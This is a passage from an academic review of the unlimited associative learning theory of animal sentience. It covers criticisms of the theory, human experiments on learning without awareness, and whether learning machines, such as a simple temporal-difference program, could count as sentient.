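If **intentionality** only means that something in the animal stands for a stimulus when the animal stores an association, limited associative learning requires it too. It could also mean that the animal has a map of its surroundings and its body, or that it represents its goals. The rats' response to the devalued food is good evidence that they represented the food as a goal, but it does not show that they had a map of their bodies.

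**Agency and embodiment** have a weaker connection to UAL. In principle, a harnessed bee could show all five features of UAL by extending its tongue at the right moments. Having a body and moving don't distinguish the bee from *Aplysia*. The connection would be stronger if UAL required animals to learn new sequences of actions, but in 2016 Bronfman and colleagues allowed either the stimulus or the action to be the new compound, so an animal could qualify without learning a new sequence.

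**Self–other registration** has the same problem. A harnessed bee would need little more than the fixed signal that roundworms subtract when they move. Animals with more variable movements probably need a model of their bodies, but because of how they move rather than how they learn. The behavioural sign that Birch and colleagues give for this hallmark, that some people disown parts of their bodies after a stroke, is not a learning task.

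Irvine divides the list in a similar way. She argues that UAL largely redescribes binding, global broadcasting, integration over time and evaluation as learning tasks. Ginsburg and Jablonka had criticized other approaches to consciousness for merely redescribing the conditions they started from, and Irvine thinks the same criticism applies to UAL.

Redescription is not a serious problem if the purpose is to test for the hallmarks, but it means that a UAL test provides less independent support than the analogy with heredity suggests. Unlimited heredity is interesting because it requires a metabolism and a membrane, which are very different from heredity, whereas a compound learning test is more like a direct test of binding.

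Irvine's other objection is more damaging to step 2. She argues that an animal's ability to represent its own moving body in space would be a better marker of intentionality, agency, embodiment and self–other registration. Other researchers have already proposed this ability as sufficient for consciousness. Spatial learning probably depends on it, but Irvine thinks tests of associative learning are a poor way to find out whether an animal can control a complex body as its surroundings change. She suggests using several markers, each for part of the list.

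Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, accepts that the hallmarks were important in the evolution of consciousness but thinks unlimited associative learning may have a more limited role.

In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) replied to nine commentaries and to the criticism that they had neglected spatial modelling. They presented a minimal functional architecture for UAL, meant to link the hallmarks. Bronfman and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2016. In their model, separate units combine information from the senses, plan movements, assign value and store compound memories, and all of them feed into a central unit that forms associations. An animal built this way would distinguish itself from the world because it would compare its planned movements with what it senses.

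This is a more promising defence than matching the hallmarks one by one, since a single system would have all of them. But it shows only that one way of producing UAL brings the hallmarks with it, whereas Step 2 requires that every evolved way does. Vertebrates, insects and cephalopods probably evolved UAL separately, so comparing them could test this. If all three groups had the same kind of architecture, despite their very different brains, that would be good evidence that UAL depends on it.

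A longer list of hallmarks is more likely to suffice for sentience, but UAL is less likely to require everything on it. Suppose someone is 95% sure that UAL requires each of binding, integration over time and flexible evaluation, and 80% sure of each of the other five. If these judgements are independent, the chance that UAL requires all eight is only about 28%. If UAL requires either all or none of the five less certain hallmarks, the chance could be close to 80%. A researcher who thinks that the first three are enough for sentience can ignore the rest and be at least 85% confident that UAL requires those three. The strength of the argument therefore depends on which hallmarks a person thinks sentience needs.

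### What the absence of UAL shows

Because UAL is only a positive marker, its absence does not rule out sentience, and Birch and colleagues say that readers who want to know which animals are not conscious will be disappointed. Their theory is often easy to confuse with two stronger claims:

- **Only animals with UAL are sentient.** This does not follow from steps 1 to 4. Sentience might need only a few of the hallmarks, and an animal could have those without UAL.
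- **Only UAL is evidence of sentience.** This does not follow either. If the hallmarks are jointly sufficient, anything else that shows an animal has them all would be just as good, and someone who accepts a different marker, such as the spatial one Irvine prefers, can use that.

Jablonka and Ginsburg look for evidence of UAL outside learning experiments. The male Australian peacock spider raises two brightly coloured flaps, waves a pair of legs, sways and vibrates, and a female may eat a male whose display fails to impress her. They argue that such displays could only have evolved if females could perceive, compare and evaluate complex patterns, which they take as a sign of UAL and therefore of sentience. The display is good evidence that females can tell complex patterns apart, but weaker evidence of UAL, because a female's preference for the pattern could be inborn rather than learned.

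An individual may also be sentient without being able to show UAL. Bronfman and colleagues give the example of newborn babies, who have the brain organization that evolved along with UAL, which is enough for experience, but have not yet stored the memories that such learning builds on. Bronfman and colleagues compare them to a cell whose nucleus has been removed. The cell has lost its hereditary material, but the systems that evolved alongside that material still work, and biologists still call the cell alive.

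The status of species that have only limited learning is more controversial. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, Louis Irwin and Walter Veit would find UAL too demanding, because they think that a sense of self and the capacity to evaluate things through feeling are enough for consciousness. Their position raises the question of whether UAL marks the first experiences or a later, richer and more stable kind of experience in animals that already felt something.

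Bronfman and colleagues answer that an animal with only some of the components of UAL might have some sentience, but that evolution would not maintain it without selection for UAL. This leaves open whether sentient animals without UAL ever existed, so UAL may mark lasting sentience rather than its first appearance. The claim also needs more support, because roundworms and sea slugs survive with limited learning, and it is unclear why natural selection could maintain that learning but not any simple feelings that accompanied it.

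Jablonka and Ginsburg gave a stronger answer in 2025, arguing that evaluating things through feeling requires all the capacities behind UAL, so Irwin and Veit are wrong to treat such evaluation as a simpler starting point. If so, no species could have felt anything before it had those capacities. They also write that the world before UAL had no integrated patterns that anything could feel or perceive. These claims go beyond using UAL as a positive marker, and steps 1 to 4 do not support them.

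Other critics want the theory to identify organisms that are not conscious. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka decline to add a negative marker that would rule out consciousness in plants, though they maintain that there is no positive evidence for it. This is consistent with their method, because a negative marker would require showing that some capacity is necessary for sentience, and they deliberately avoid that claim.

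The question is harder to avoid for people who think all living things are sentient, a view Birch and colleagues call biopsychism. Sharov notes that some biologists find learning even in bacteria and regard such processes as cognition or consciousness. Birch and colleagues reply that biopsychists can accept the argument for UAL and add that sentience is much more widespread. They also invite biopsychists to propose a simpler marker that single cells could have, and to show that it requires a set of capacities sufficient for consciousness.

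The absence of UAL can still be some evidence against sentience. Suppose someone initially gives a species a 50% chance of being sentient, and thinks that 60% of sentient species have UAL and that no other species do. If careful tests show that this species lacks UAL, the chance that it is sentient falls to about 29%. If only 10% of sentient species have UAL, the chance falls only to about 47%. Birch and colleagues do not estimate how common sentience without UAL is, so their framework does not determine how much a negative result should count.

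Limited associative learning does not establish that an animal is sentient, but it could be some evidence of sentience if it is more common in sentient species than in others. Habituation is so widespread that it provides almost no evidence of sentience.

### How the threshold moved

Ginsburg and Jablonka did not always put the threshold at UAL. In *The Transition to Experiencing* (2007), they suggested that even the lowest level of learning came with a kind of experience. On their account, the constant activity of a nerve net produced a vague overall sensation, which became more distinct once the first animals with nervous systems could habituate and sensitize. They called this "limited experiencing" and regarded it as a side effect of nervous activity that did not influence what the animal learned.

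Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed that basic consciousness came next, with associative learning, because natural selection cannot determine in advance whether a connection that is new to an individual is good or bad for it. The animal has to judge this for itself, and they proposed that feelings allow it to do so. For example, a hungry worm finds food near a particular smell. Later, the smell evokes a similar state of hunger, which drives the worm to search until it has eaten. They called such states "categorizing sensory states" and identified them with basic feelings. They wrote that associative learning was necessary and sufficient for basic consciousness in animals.

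They were less sure whether animals with very few nerve cells, such as *C. elegans*, were conscious. But they were inclined to call an animal conscious, however limited its consciousness, if integrated sensations guided its actions and it could learn flexibly by association.

This account is weak because an internal signal can assign value without being felt, as serotonin may do in *Aplysia*. Ginsburg and Jablonka acknowledged that robots could learn by association without feelings, and that animals and people sometimes seem to do so too, for example under anaesthesia. They explained the animal and human cases as ones where parts of a complex nervous system had become decoupled from feelings that were originally necessary.

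That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because any example of learning without feeling could count as decoupling. Raising the threshold to UAL made the explanation unnecessary, since the theory now allows for simple conditioning without awareness. UAL without awareness would be evidence against the theory, and Birch and colleagues predict that people will never show it.

| Year | What marks sentience | Status of the listed characteristics |
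|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Associative learning in general | No fixed list |
| 2016 | UAL | Seven, each necessary and together sufficient |
| 2020 | UAL | Eight, together sufficient; no claim that any is necessary |
| 2025 | UAL | Eight, together sufficient; the processes behind them constitute experience |

The list grew from seven characteristics to eight mainly because Birch and colleagues separated agency and embodiment from self–other registration, while Bronfman and colleagues had treated them as one characteristic. The change from "necessary" to "sufficient" was more important. Bronfman and colleagues had described their seven characteristics as individually necessary and jointly sufficient both for minimal consciousness and for a system capable of UAL. Taken literally, this means that a system is conscious if and only if it is capable of UAL, so an animal whose brain could not support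 UAL would not be conscious.

Bronfman and colleagues nevertheless insisted that UAL was only a positive marker. For babies, they could reconcile this with the claim of necessity, because babies have the underlying system but cannot yet use it to learn in this way. The two claims are harder to reconcile for a species that never evolved the system. Birch and colleagues removed this inconsistency in 2020 by dropping the claim of necessity. Jablonka and Ginsburg's 2025 reply to Irwin and Veit brings back some of the inconsistency.

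The threshold could also move down again. Birch (2019), *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, reviewed Ginsburg and Jablonka's book before he co-authored the 2020 paper with them. He knew of no experiment showing that people can do second-order conditioning of any kind with stimuli they do not consciously perceive, but also of none that had looked for this and failed to find it. He suggested that second-order conditioning might therefore be a positive marker by itself, even with simple and familiar stimuli.

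*Aplysia* and the pond snail *Lymnaea* would then count as sentient. But the argument from the hallmarks would not support this, because second-order conditioning with simple stimuli does not seem to require binding, broadcasting or a model of the body. Evidence for the lower threshold would have to come directly from experiments on human awareness.

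## Which kinds of learning people can do without awareness

Only experiments on people can test whether unlimited associative learning (UAL) needs experience. Experimenters can check whether a bee has learned something, but only people can report what they saw or heard. For example, an experimenter can flash a picture so briefly that a volunteer reports seeing nothing, and then check whether the volunteer has learned anything about it.

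Birch and colleagues predict that experience of a stimulus and the ability to use it in UAL "should come and go together". A person who never consciously perceives a picture should be unable to:

- link it to an outcome that follows after a gap
- learn about it as a new combination of features
- do second-order conditioning with it, if it is a compound
- quickly revise its value.

Simpler kinds of learning may happen without awareness. For example, a person might learn to sweat at a picture they aren't aware of seeing if it overlaps with a shock, but not if it ends a second before the shock.

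If people could learn nothing without awareness, the theory could still be true, but the experiments would give no reason to place the boundary between limited associative learning (LAL) and UAL rather than lower in the hierarchy.

### Keeping a stimulus out of awareness

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | A picture appears for a fraction of a second, and a pattern replaces it | The mask may weaken the signal as well as remove awareness |
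| Continuous flash suppression | Changing patterns in one eye hide a picture in the other | Parts of the picture may break through |
| Attentional blink | In a rapid stream of images, people often miss a second target soon after the first | They may have seen it and forgotten it |
| Distraction | A film or a task occupies the person's attention | Lack of attention may prevent learning, whatever the person experiences |
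| Blindsight | After damage to the visual cortex, a person reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field but can still respond to things there | Few people have it, and they may have some faint conscious vision |

The philosopher Ian Phillips defends the last objection. He argues that people with blindsight have poor conscious vision and say they see nothing because they are cautious about reporting what they see.

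With any of these methods, it is hard to prove that someone was unaware. Experimenters can ask people what they saw (a subjective test) or make them guess what was there (an objective test). A person may sincerely report seeing nothing and still guess better than chance. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* notes that researchers have not agreed on which test to use.

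Some experimenters give everyone a guessing test and then analyse only the people who seem unaware. Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, cite work showing that this method is inadequate. Suppose every volunteer can identify the hidden picture 60% of the time. On a test with 20 guesses, about a quarter of them will get 10 or fewer right by chance and count as unaware, even though they see as well as everyone else.

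Being aware of a stimulus is also different from being aware of what it predicts, which psychologists call contingency awareness. A person may hear every tone in an experiment without noticing that a puff of air follows it. The UAL prediction is about awareness of the stimulus, but several of the best-known experiments measured only contingency awareness.

### Fear of things people did not see

In a typical fear experiment, a picture (the CS) comes before a mild electric shock (the US), and the experimenters measure sweating on the hand. In 2012 Candace Raio and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide the pictures. People quickly began to sweat more at the picture that came with the shock, but the effect soon faded.

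Birch describes a 2014 experiment by Ottmar Lipp and colleagues in which a shock came just as a hidden picture disappeared. People learned to sweat in response to the pictures, including those of wallabies. Few people have an inborn fear of wallabies, so the training probably did more than strengthen an existing reaction. Birch thinks the experiment comes close to showing two features of UAL without awareness, since some of the pictures were both new and compound.

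However, a person could tell one picture from another by a single feature, such as a dark patch on the left. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports unconscious fear learning with images that kept only their coarse features. The fear again appeared within a few trials and faded quickly once the unpleasant outcome stopped. This suggests that unconscious learning depends on coarse features, which makes it closer to limited associative learning.

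Evidence from blindsight also supports the idea that simple learning can survive without awareness. In 2003 Alfons Hamm and colleagues reported that a man with damage to the visual cortex on both sides startled more strongly during a visual signal that predicted something unpleasant. The study tested only one patient, though.

Other experiments found little or no learning without awareness. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, repeated an earlier experiment that used stimuli people could hardly tell apart. The 16 people who worked out which stimulus was dangerous sweated more at it, but the other 18 did not. The startle reflex did not depend on awareness. This may mean that startle learning is automatic, or only that startle is a more sensitive measure of the same learning.

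Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, recorded brain activity while people received a word together with a vibration, followed by either a loud noise or a neutral sound. Interviews afterwards showed that 50 people had noticed the rule and 31 had not. Only the aware group showed signs of learning. But *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* reports that unaware participants still distinguished threat from safety, though less well than aware ones. Some of them may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

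Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed research on unconscious fear conditioning in a 2020 meta-analysis, which later researchers cite as evidence that fear conditioning needs awareness. The case for unconscious fear learning is weak, and where it occurs, it seems to be simple and short-lived.

### Blinking before a puff of air

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay and trace conditioning, using a sound and a puff of air to the eye. In the trace version, the puff came half a second to a second after the sound stopped. They then asked the volunteers how the sound and the puff were related. Volunteers learned to blink in delay conditioning whether or not they had noticed the relation, but only those who had noticed it succeeded in trace conditioning.

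This is close to the pattern that Birch and colleagues predict, but the volunteers heard the sounds. The experiment therefore suggests that a person must notice a relation to learn across a gap, which demands more than experiencing the sound. An animal might experience a sound without noticing what it predicts.

In a follow-up in 2000, people had to predict either the puff or their own blinks. Only those predicting the puff succeeded in trace conditioning, perhaps because watching for blinks drew the others' attention away from how the sound and the puff were related.

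Researchers still dispute whether delay conditioning can happen without awareness. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, Lovibond and Shanks disagreed with Clark and Squire, and several researchers hold that nobody has proved unconscious delay or trace conditioning. In a later experiment, researchers hid the relation between a picture and a puff of air by mixing two tasks. Many people missed the relation and did not learn to blink at the right picture. Telling people about the relation greatly increased their awareness and their blinking.

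*Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* reports that volunteers can produce voluntary blinks that look conditioned. Someone who has worked out that a puff of air is coming may close their eyes in time, so awareness may cause some of the blinks that experimenters count as conditioned.

In 2012 Anat Arzi and colleagues reported trace conditioning in people who were asleep. They paired sounds with pleasant or unpleasant smells, and the sleepers began to sniff more strongly at sounds that predicted pleasant smells. This could be a counterexample to the UAL prediction, but sleepers may have some experience, as dreamers do, and they could not report at the time whether they heard the sounds. The learning also involved a simple sound and an existing response, so it showed at most one feature of UAL.

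### Hidden symbols and money

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, reported that people can learn which hidden symbols bring money. Twenty volunteers each did three sessions of 120 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, one of three abstract symbols appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking patterns, and the volunteer chose between a safe response and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after the third.

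By the end, volunteers chose correctly 63% of the time and earned an average of £7.50, whereas guessing would have averaged zero. When they finally saw the symbols, they also preferred the rewarding ones to the punishing ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, followed the prediction errors of a simple learning model.

To check awareness, the team showed volunteers two masked symbols and asked whether they could perceive a difference. The volunteers got 48% right on average, no better than chance. The team excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols.

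This check could miss occasional glimpses. If a volunteer glimpsed the symbol on a quarter of the trials, chose correctly on those and guessed on the rest, they would be right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as in the experiment. To tell whether two symbols differed, however, the volunteer would have to glimpse both, which would happen in only one pair out of 16 and give a score of about 53%. The volunteers scored 48%, and none of them recognized the symbols afterwards. Both results count somewhat against this explanation, but 20 volunteers are too few to rule it out.

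If the result were right, it would be a problem for the UAL prediction, because the symbols were new and disappeared before the outcome.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment mostly failed. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, made the task more sensitive and still found evidence that people did not learn. In a second experiment, they made the symbol, the action and the outcome overlap in time, and replaced money with a reward that is pleasant in itself. These changes should have made simple learning more likely, but people still did not learn.

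In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) then planned a registered replication of the original experiment, meaning that a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) report in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* that this replication failed too.

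In the 2024 experiment, 38 volunteers learned to press a key for one symbol and not for another. After every trial, the team asked whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether the volunteer had any confidence in the answer. The team discarded trials with a hidden symbol if the answer was both correct and confident. It also excluded 12 people who had seen too many of the hidden symbols and one who seemed inattentive.

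The measure of learning, d′, is zero if a person presses equally often for good and bad symbols. It averaged 2.90 when the symbols were visible, which corresponds to pressing for about 93% of good symbols and 7% of bad ones, and 0.03 when they were hidden. The results with hidden symbols were about 17 times as likely if no learning had occurred as if it had (a Bayes factor of about 17).

Independent results are important because several of the failed replications come from the same group of collaborators. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, found that people's learning depended on how well they could tell the masked cues apart. By contrast, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, reported learning from hidden cues in two experiments, but only when people attended to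 the place where the cue appeared.

The failures are harder to interpret because, in a further result from 2024, people who had learned the task with visible symbols could not apply what they had learned once the symbols were hidden. The masks, or the removal of the trials on which people saw the most, may have left too little signal for the symbols to influence any choice. If so, the experiment cannot show whether learning in particular needs awareness.

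### Reversals, new values and combinations

Travers and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can revise what they have learned. Volunteers saw an arrow pointing left or right, then responded to a target that appeared on one side. The arrow pointed to the target's side 75% of the time in one block but only 25% of the time in another, where people who learned the new rule would expect the target on the side opposite the one the arrow indicated.

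Hidden arrows still affected how fast people responded, which shows that the brain had processed them. But people adjusted to the reversal only when they could see the arrows. In a second experiment, which measured eye movements, people adjusted to changes in the arrows' reliability only when the arrows were visible.

This is good evidence that rapid revision needs awareness, because the hidden signal did have an effect. But that effect came from a lifelong habit of following arrows, not from anything people learned during the experiment, so the results do not show that simple learning survives without awareness.

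Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested whether habits can be triggered without awareness. They gave 100 volunteers 400 practice trials of taking or refusing symbols that stood for ice creams, then changed which ice creams were worth taking. When the symbols were visible, people did worse if the new values conflicted with their habits. When the symbols were hidden, the 75 people in the final analysis performed at chance and did not fall back on their habits, even though habits link a stimulus directly to a response and so should be among the easiest things to trigger without awareness.

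One experiment suggests that unseen cues can prompt people to retrieve the updated value of a food. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, an article on fish sentience, cites research in which hidden pictures of pizza or pie selectively changed how people responded after they had eaten their fill. Because these people were following instructions, the experiment does not show that they could learn a new response to a hidden signal.

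The evidence that people can learn new combinations without awareness is weaker. Birch describes a 2018 experiment in which Ryan Scott and colleagues paired spoken names with pictures of professions and reported that people learned the pairs without being aware of the names or the pictures. Birch accepts that this would show at most that people can learn about new and compound stimuli unconsciously. Even that is doubtful, since people could have linked one distinctive sound with one distinctive shape. Negative patterning with hidden stimuli would be a stricter test.

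The experiments on hidden symbols and arrows did not test second-order conditioning, so the gap that Birch pointed out in 2019 remains.

An experiment on learning about combinations of features would also need to control for difficulty. Suppose a person registers each feature of a faint picture correctly 70% of the time. They could then be right 70% of the time on a task that depends on one feature. If the answer depends on whether two features match, they are right only when both register correctly (49%) or both register wrongly (9%), for a total of 58%. A weak signal would therefore impair learning about combinations more than learning about single features, even if awareness made no difference. A fair comparison would include a picture that people consciously see, but blurred so that they identify its features no better than the hidden picture's.

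### Gottlieb's objection

In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, Gottlieb (2024) argues that only a few theories of consciousness clearly support treating trace conditioning, or the rest of unlimited associative learning (UAL), as evidence that an animal is conscious. He is criticizing Birch's "theory-light" approach to animals, which assumes only that conscious perception of a stimulus makes certain abilities easier or possible, and looks for those abilities without relying on a full theory of consciousness. Gottlieb thinks that UAL only appears neutral between theories.

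His argument has four main steps:

1. Trace conditioning requires attention and working memory, so the brain must make the stimulus globally accessible.
2. Trace conditioning is therefore evidence of consciousness only if global access is.
3. For global access to be evidence, it must make consciousness probable, and there must probably be an explanatory connection between the two.
4. Most theories of consciousness reject that connection.

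The connection holds under global workspace theory, which identifies consciousness with global access. According to Gottlieb, it also holds under Jesse Prinz's theory, which ties consciousness to attention and working memory, and Hakwan Lau's, in which the brain checks whether its perceptions reflect reality. It does not hold under higher-order theories or under recurrent processing theory, which places experience in signals that loop back within the visual areas and can occur without global access. Fruit flies can do trace conditioning with visual cues across gaps of up to 20 seconds, but on most of these theories this would not make them conscious.

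Gottlieb's third step seems too strict. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, although neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, a supporter of recurrent processing theory could say that a stimulus rarely reaches working memory without the looping signals that produce experience. Gottlieb replies that if different kinds of brain produce consciousness in different ways, a neural cause that links working memory and experience in one species might not link them in another. This is a serious problem for inferences about bees, but less so for inferences about rats.

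He also reduces the eight hallmarks of consciousness largely to global access, which leaves out agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other. Midbrain theory, which he says rejects the connection, bases consciousness on a model of the body in space, so its supporters might find those missing hallmarks the most persuasive. His step from trace conditioning to all of UAL assumes that the five features cluster closely, and the evidence for that is weak.

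Gottlieb's objection succeeds against using trace conditioning alone as a marker, because someone who doubts global workspace theory has much less reason to accept that marker than someone who believes the theory. Gottlieb grants that evidence on two theories might still be enough to justify precautions about animal welfare.

### Where the human evidence puts the line

| Kind of learning | Prediction without awareness | Evidence so far |
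|---|---|---|
| Delay conditioning of a blink | May survive | Survived in Clark and Squire's experiment, but critics dispute it |
| Simple fear conditioning | May survive | Mixed; any effect seems to fade fast |
| Acting for a reward that overlaps with the cue | May survive | Did not survive |
| Trace conditioning | Fails | Failed in people who missed the relation; reported in sleepers |
| Acting for a reward after a gap | Fails | Early success, then mostly failed replications |
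| Reversal | Fails | Failed |
| New combinations | Fails | No strict test |
| Second-order conditioning | Fails | No known test |

The lower five rows mostly fit the theory, though two have not been properly tested. The top three rows do not clearly show that limited associative learning (LAL) can happen without awareness. The results would therefore also fit a theory that draws the line below LAL, so that all associative learning needs awareness.

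Experiments on rats are evidence against that lower line. Birch cites research by James Grau showing that rats can learn to avoid shocks to their legs even after surgeons cut the spinal cord and no signal from the legs reaches the brain. Unless the cord itself feels something, learning about one's own actions does not always require experience. The failures with hidden symbols may therefore be due to weak signals or to the particular task.

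### From people to bees and octopuses

Even a perfect dissociation in people would not prove that bees are sentient. People might need awareness for UAL because of how human brains work, while bees achieve it some other way, just as most people have to concentrate to multiply 347 by 28 but a pocket calculator does not. The inference from people to other animals is stronger for rats and rabbits, which have a hippocampus and much else in common with people, than for octopuses, whose UAL probably evolved separately.

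Even if people can do LAL without awareness, that would not show that an animal limited to LAL feels nothing. A volunteer who learns about a hidden picture is still aware of the room, the chair and the shock. The experiment shows that the volunteer did not need to be aware of the picture to learn about it, but it does not show whether a sea slug has any experience at all.

A clear case of UAL without awareness in people would be a more serious problem for using UAL as a marker of consciousness, because it would show that UAL can happen without conscious experience. Birch notes that consciousness might still make UAL faster or more reliable, but finding UAL in an octopus would then be much weaker evidence that the octopus is sentient.

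Experimenters could also use the method on animals. Birch and colleagues predict that under conditions equivalent to masking in people, animals with UAL will fail UAL tasks but still manage simpler learning. Gottlieb cites evidence that distraction disrupts trace conditioning in insects as it does in people. If masking abolished a bee's negative patterning but not its learning about single features, and equally faint but unmasked stimuli did not have this effect, then masking would block and spare the same kinds of learning in bees as the theory says it does in people.

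## Artificial learners

Humans and octopuses share a distant ancestor and are made of living cells. Neither is true of computer programs, so the inference from human learning to felt experience is weakest for machines. Ginsburg and Jablonka limit their claim about unlimited associative learning (UAL) to living organisms. Their reasons for this limit have changed over the years, and each reason has different consequences for a machine that passes every learning test.

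### What Ginsburg and Jablonka say about machines

In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues denied that UAL is sufficient for consciousness in artificial systems. They compared a learning machine to a genetic algorithm, a program that copies long strings of digits with mutations and recombination. Such a program has unlimited heredity, but the computer running it is not alive. In an animal, UAL is part of a system that also includes hormones, immune cells and electric fields that unify the body. A machine might learn just as well without these, so its learning would not be evidence that it had them.

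In 2020, Birch and colleagues allowed that people might build a machine with no body that has UAL but lacks the eight hallmarks of consciousness. They argued that this would not refute the theory, because the machine's ability would derive from that of its designers. They compared the machine to a virus, whose unlimited heredity depends on living cells, so viruses could not exist in a world without cells. A computer virus also depends on a living thing, the person who wrote it. Similarly, a machine with UAL could exist only in a world where animals had already evolved UAL.

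Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, consider how to build a machine capable of unlimited associative learning (UAL). They argue that domain-general learning, which is not tied to one kind of task, needs the same architecture in a machine as UAL does in animals. That architecture requires great sensitivity to the surroundings and an ultimate value, such as self-maintenance, that gives all the machine's behaviour a shared context. They suggest that the machine may have to be made of soft materials, and that its body and behaviour may have to develop together in stages. They claim only that such a robot would bring engineers closer to a sentient machine.

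The 2020 and 2021 papers are hard to reconcile. If a machine needs the UAL architecture for open-ended learning, any machine that learns this way will have most of the hallmarks, and the exception that Birch and colleagues allowed may never occur. If the exception can occur, the architecture is only one way to achieve open-ended learning.

### What "derived" leaves open

Researchers can still use UAL as a marker for dating if they distinguish original from derived UAL, because artificial systems built in future will not change when the first animals with UAL lived.

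However, this distinction can't settle whether a particular machine is sentient. Suppose a chemist assembled a working cell from bottled chemicals. Its heredity would derive from human design, but the cell would still be alive if it had a metabolism, a membrane and the other capacities on Gánti's list. A computer virus also has derived heredity, but it is not alive. A biologist has to check the list to tell them apart. Likewise, both sentient and non-sentient machines could be "derived", and only a direct search for the hallmarks would distinguish them.

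The reply therefore saves the marker by giving up any verdict on machines. That is reasonable for a theory about evolution, but it limits what the theory can contribute to debates about AI. In *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness*, Halina, Harrison and Klein make the broader complaint that the UAL framework cannot settle important edge cases because it does not commit to any mechanism that produces consciousness. For the same reason, they think, it cannot distinguish a real cluster of properties from a "clutter" of properties that merely occur together.

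A machine could also weaken the theory without being a strict counterexample. The argument for UAL depends on the assumption that an evolved organism needs all eight hallmarks to learn in this way. If engineers achieved the same learning with a few simple parts, evolution might have found a similarly simple method. Gánti's argument avoids the equivalent problem because a long copying molecule loose in a chemical soup breaks down. Birch and colleagues would need a comparable reason why a nervous system could not use the engineers' method. There may be one, since no programmer labels an animal's stimuli or restarts it after a fatal mistake, but they have not worked it out.

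Autonomy may be a better dividing line than ancestry. Jablonka and Ginsburg wrote in 2025 that any autonomous system with open-ended heredity, anywhere in the universe, must have all the capacities of life. An autonomous system, in their sense, maintains and generates itself, which a virus does not. They describe the conscious system as living and autopoietic, meaning that it continually produces its own parts. If the same rule applies to learning, a program that depends on people for power, repairs and goals resembles a virus, whatever it can learn.

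The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, imagines a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, detects and discards its faulty parts, and builds or orders replacements. He thinks it could plausibly count as autopoietic, meaning that it produces and maintains itself. If it also had unlimited associative learning, Jablonka and Ginsburg would have to say either that it was probably sentient or that sentience depends on something besides self-maintenance, such as being made of cells.

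### Second-order conditioning in a few lines of code

Machines can easily reproduce habituation, the lowest level of the hierarchy, with a leaky integrator that stores one number. Associative learning is not much harder to implement, since the Rescorla–Wagner rule is a single line of arithmetic.

Some features of UAL take almost as little computation. For example, a program that learns by the temporal-difference rule might store one value for each stimulus, its estimate of the reward to come. It discounts a reward one step away to 0.9 of its full worth, and each trial moves a stored value halfway towards its target (a learning rate of 0.5). Reward has always followed stimulus S1, so S1 has a value of 1. The experimenter then presents a new stimulus, S2, followed by S1 without a reward.

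The target for S2 is the reward that arrives, which is 0, plus 0.9 times the value of S1. That makes 0.9, so the value of S2 rises from 0 to 0.45. Nothing follows S1, so its target is 0 and its value falls from 1 to 0.5.

| Unrewarded trials | Value of S2 | Value of S1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The program has passed the usual test of second-order conditioning, because S2 gained value without coming before a reward. As the table shows, this gain fades unless real rewards renew the value of S1.

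Nobody would call this program sentient because of those two numbers. Birch once suggested that second-order conditioning might by itself be a marker of sentience, but that suggestion could apply only to animals. Schwitzgebel calls the general difficulty the Problem of Minimal Instantiation. Most theories of consciousness list conditions that a tiny program can meet, so their proponents have to explain why the program is not conscious.

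### Combinations, gaps and new values

If the same program adds up the values of the stimuli, it cannot solve negative patterning, in which two stimuli bring a reward separately but not together. A table with a row for each combination of stimuli would solve this problem, but 30 stimuli would require more than a billion rows, and the program could not apply what it learned about one row to similar ones.

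Networks with an intermediate layer of units avoid this. One unit that responds only to the combination is enough, and training on examples can produce it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed this in a small network trained on the exclusive-or problem, which has the same structure as negative patterning.

A program needs some form of memory to learn across a time gap. Suppose stimulus S leads to a blank interval and then a reward of 1, while stimulus N leads to the same blank interval and then nothing. A program without memory cannot tell the two intervals apart. If S and N are equally common and rewards are not discounted, it learns a value of 0.5 for the blank interval and passes that value back to both stimuli.

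The program can also mark each stimulus with what machine-learning researchers call an eligibility trace. The trace halves at every step, and later errors change the value of any stimulus that is still marked. Over many trials, S settles at 0.75 and N at 0.25. The trace works much like the calcium in an *Aplysia* touch cell, and it contains no representation of the missing stimulus.

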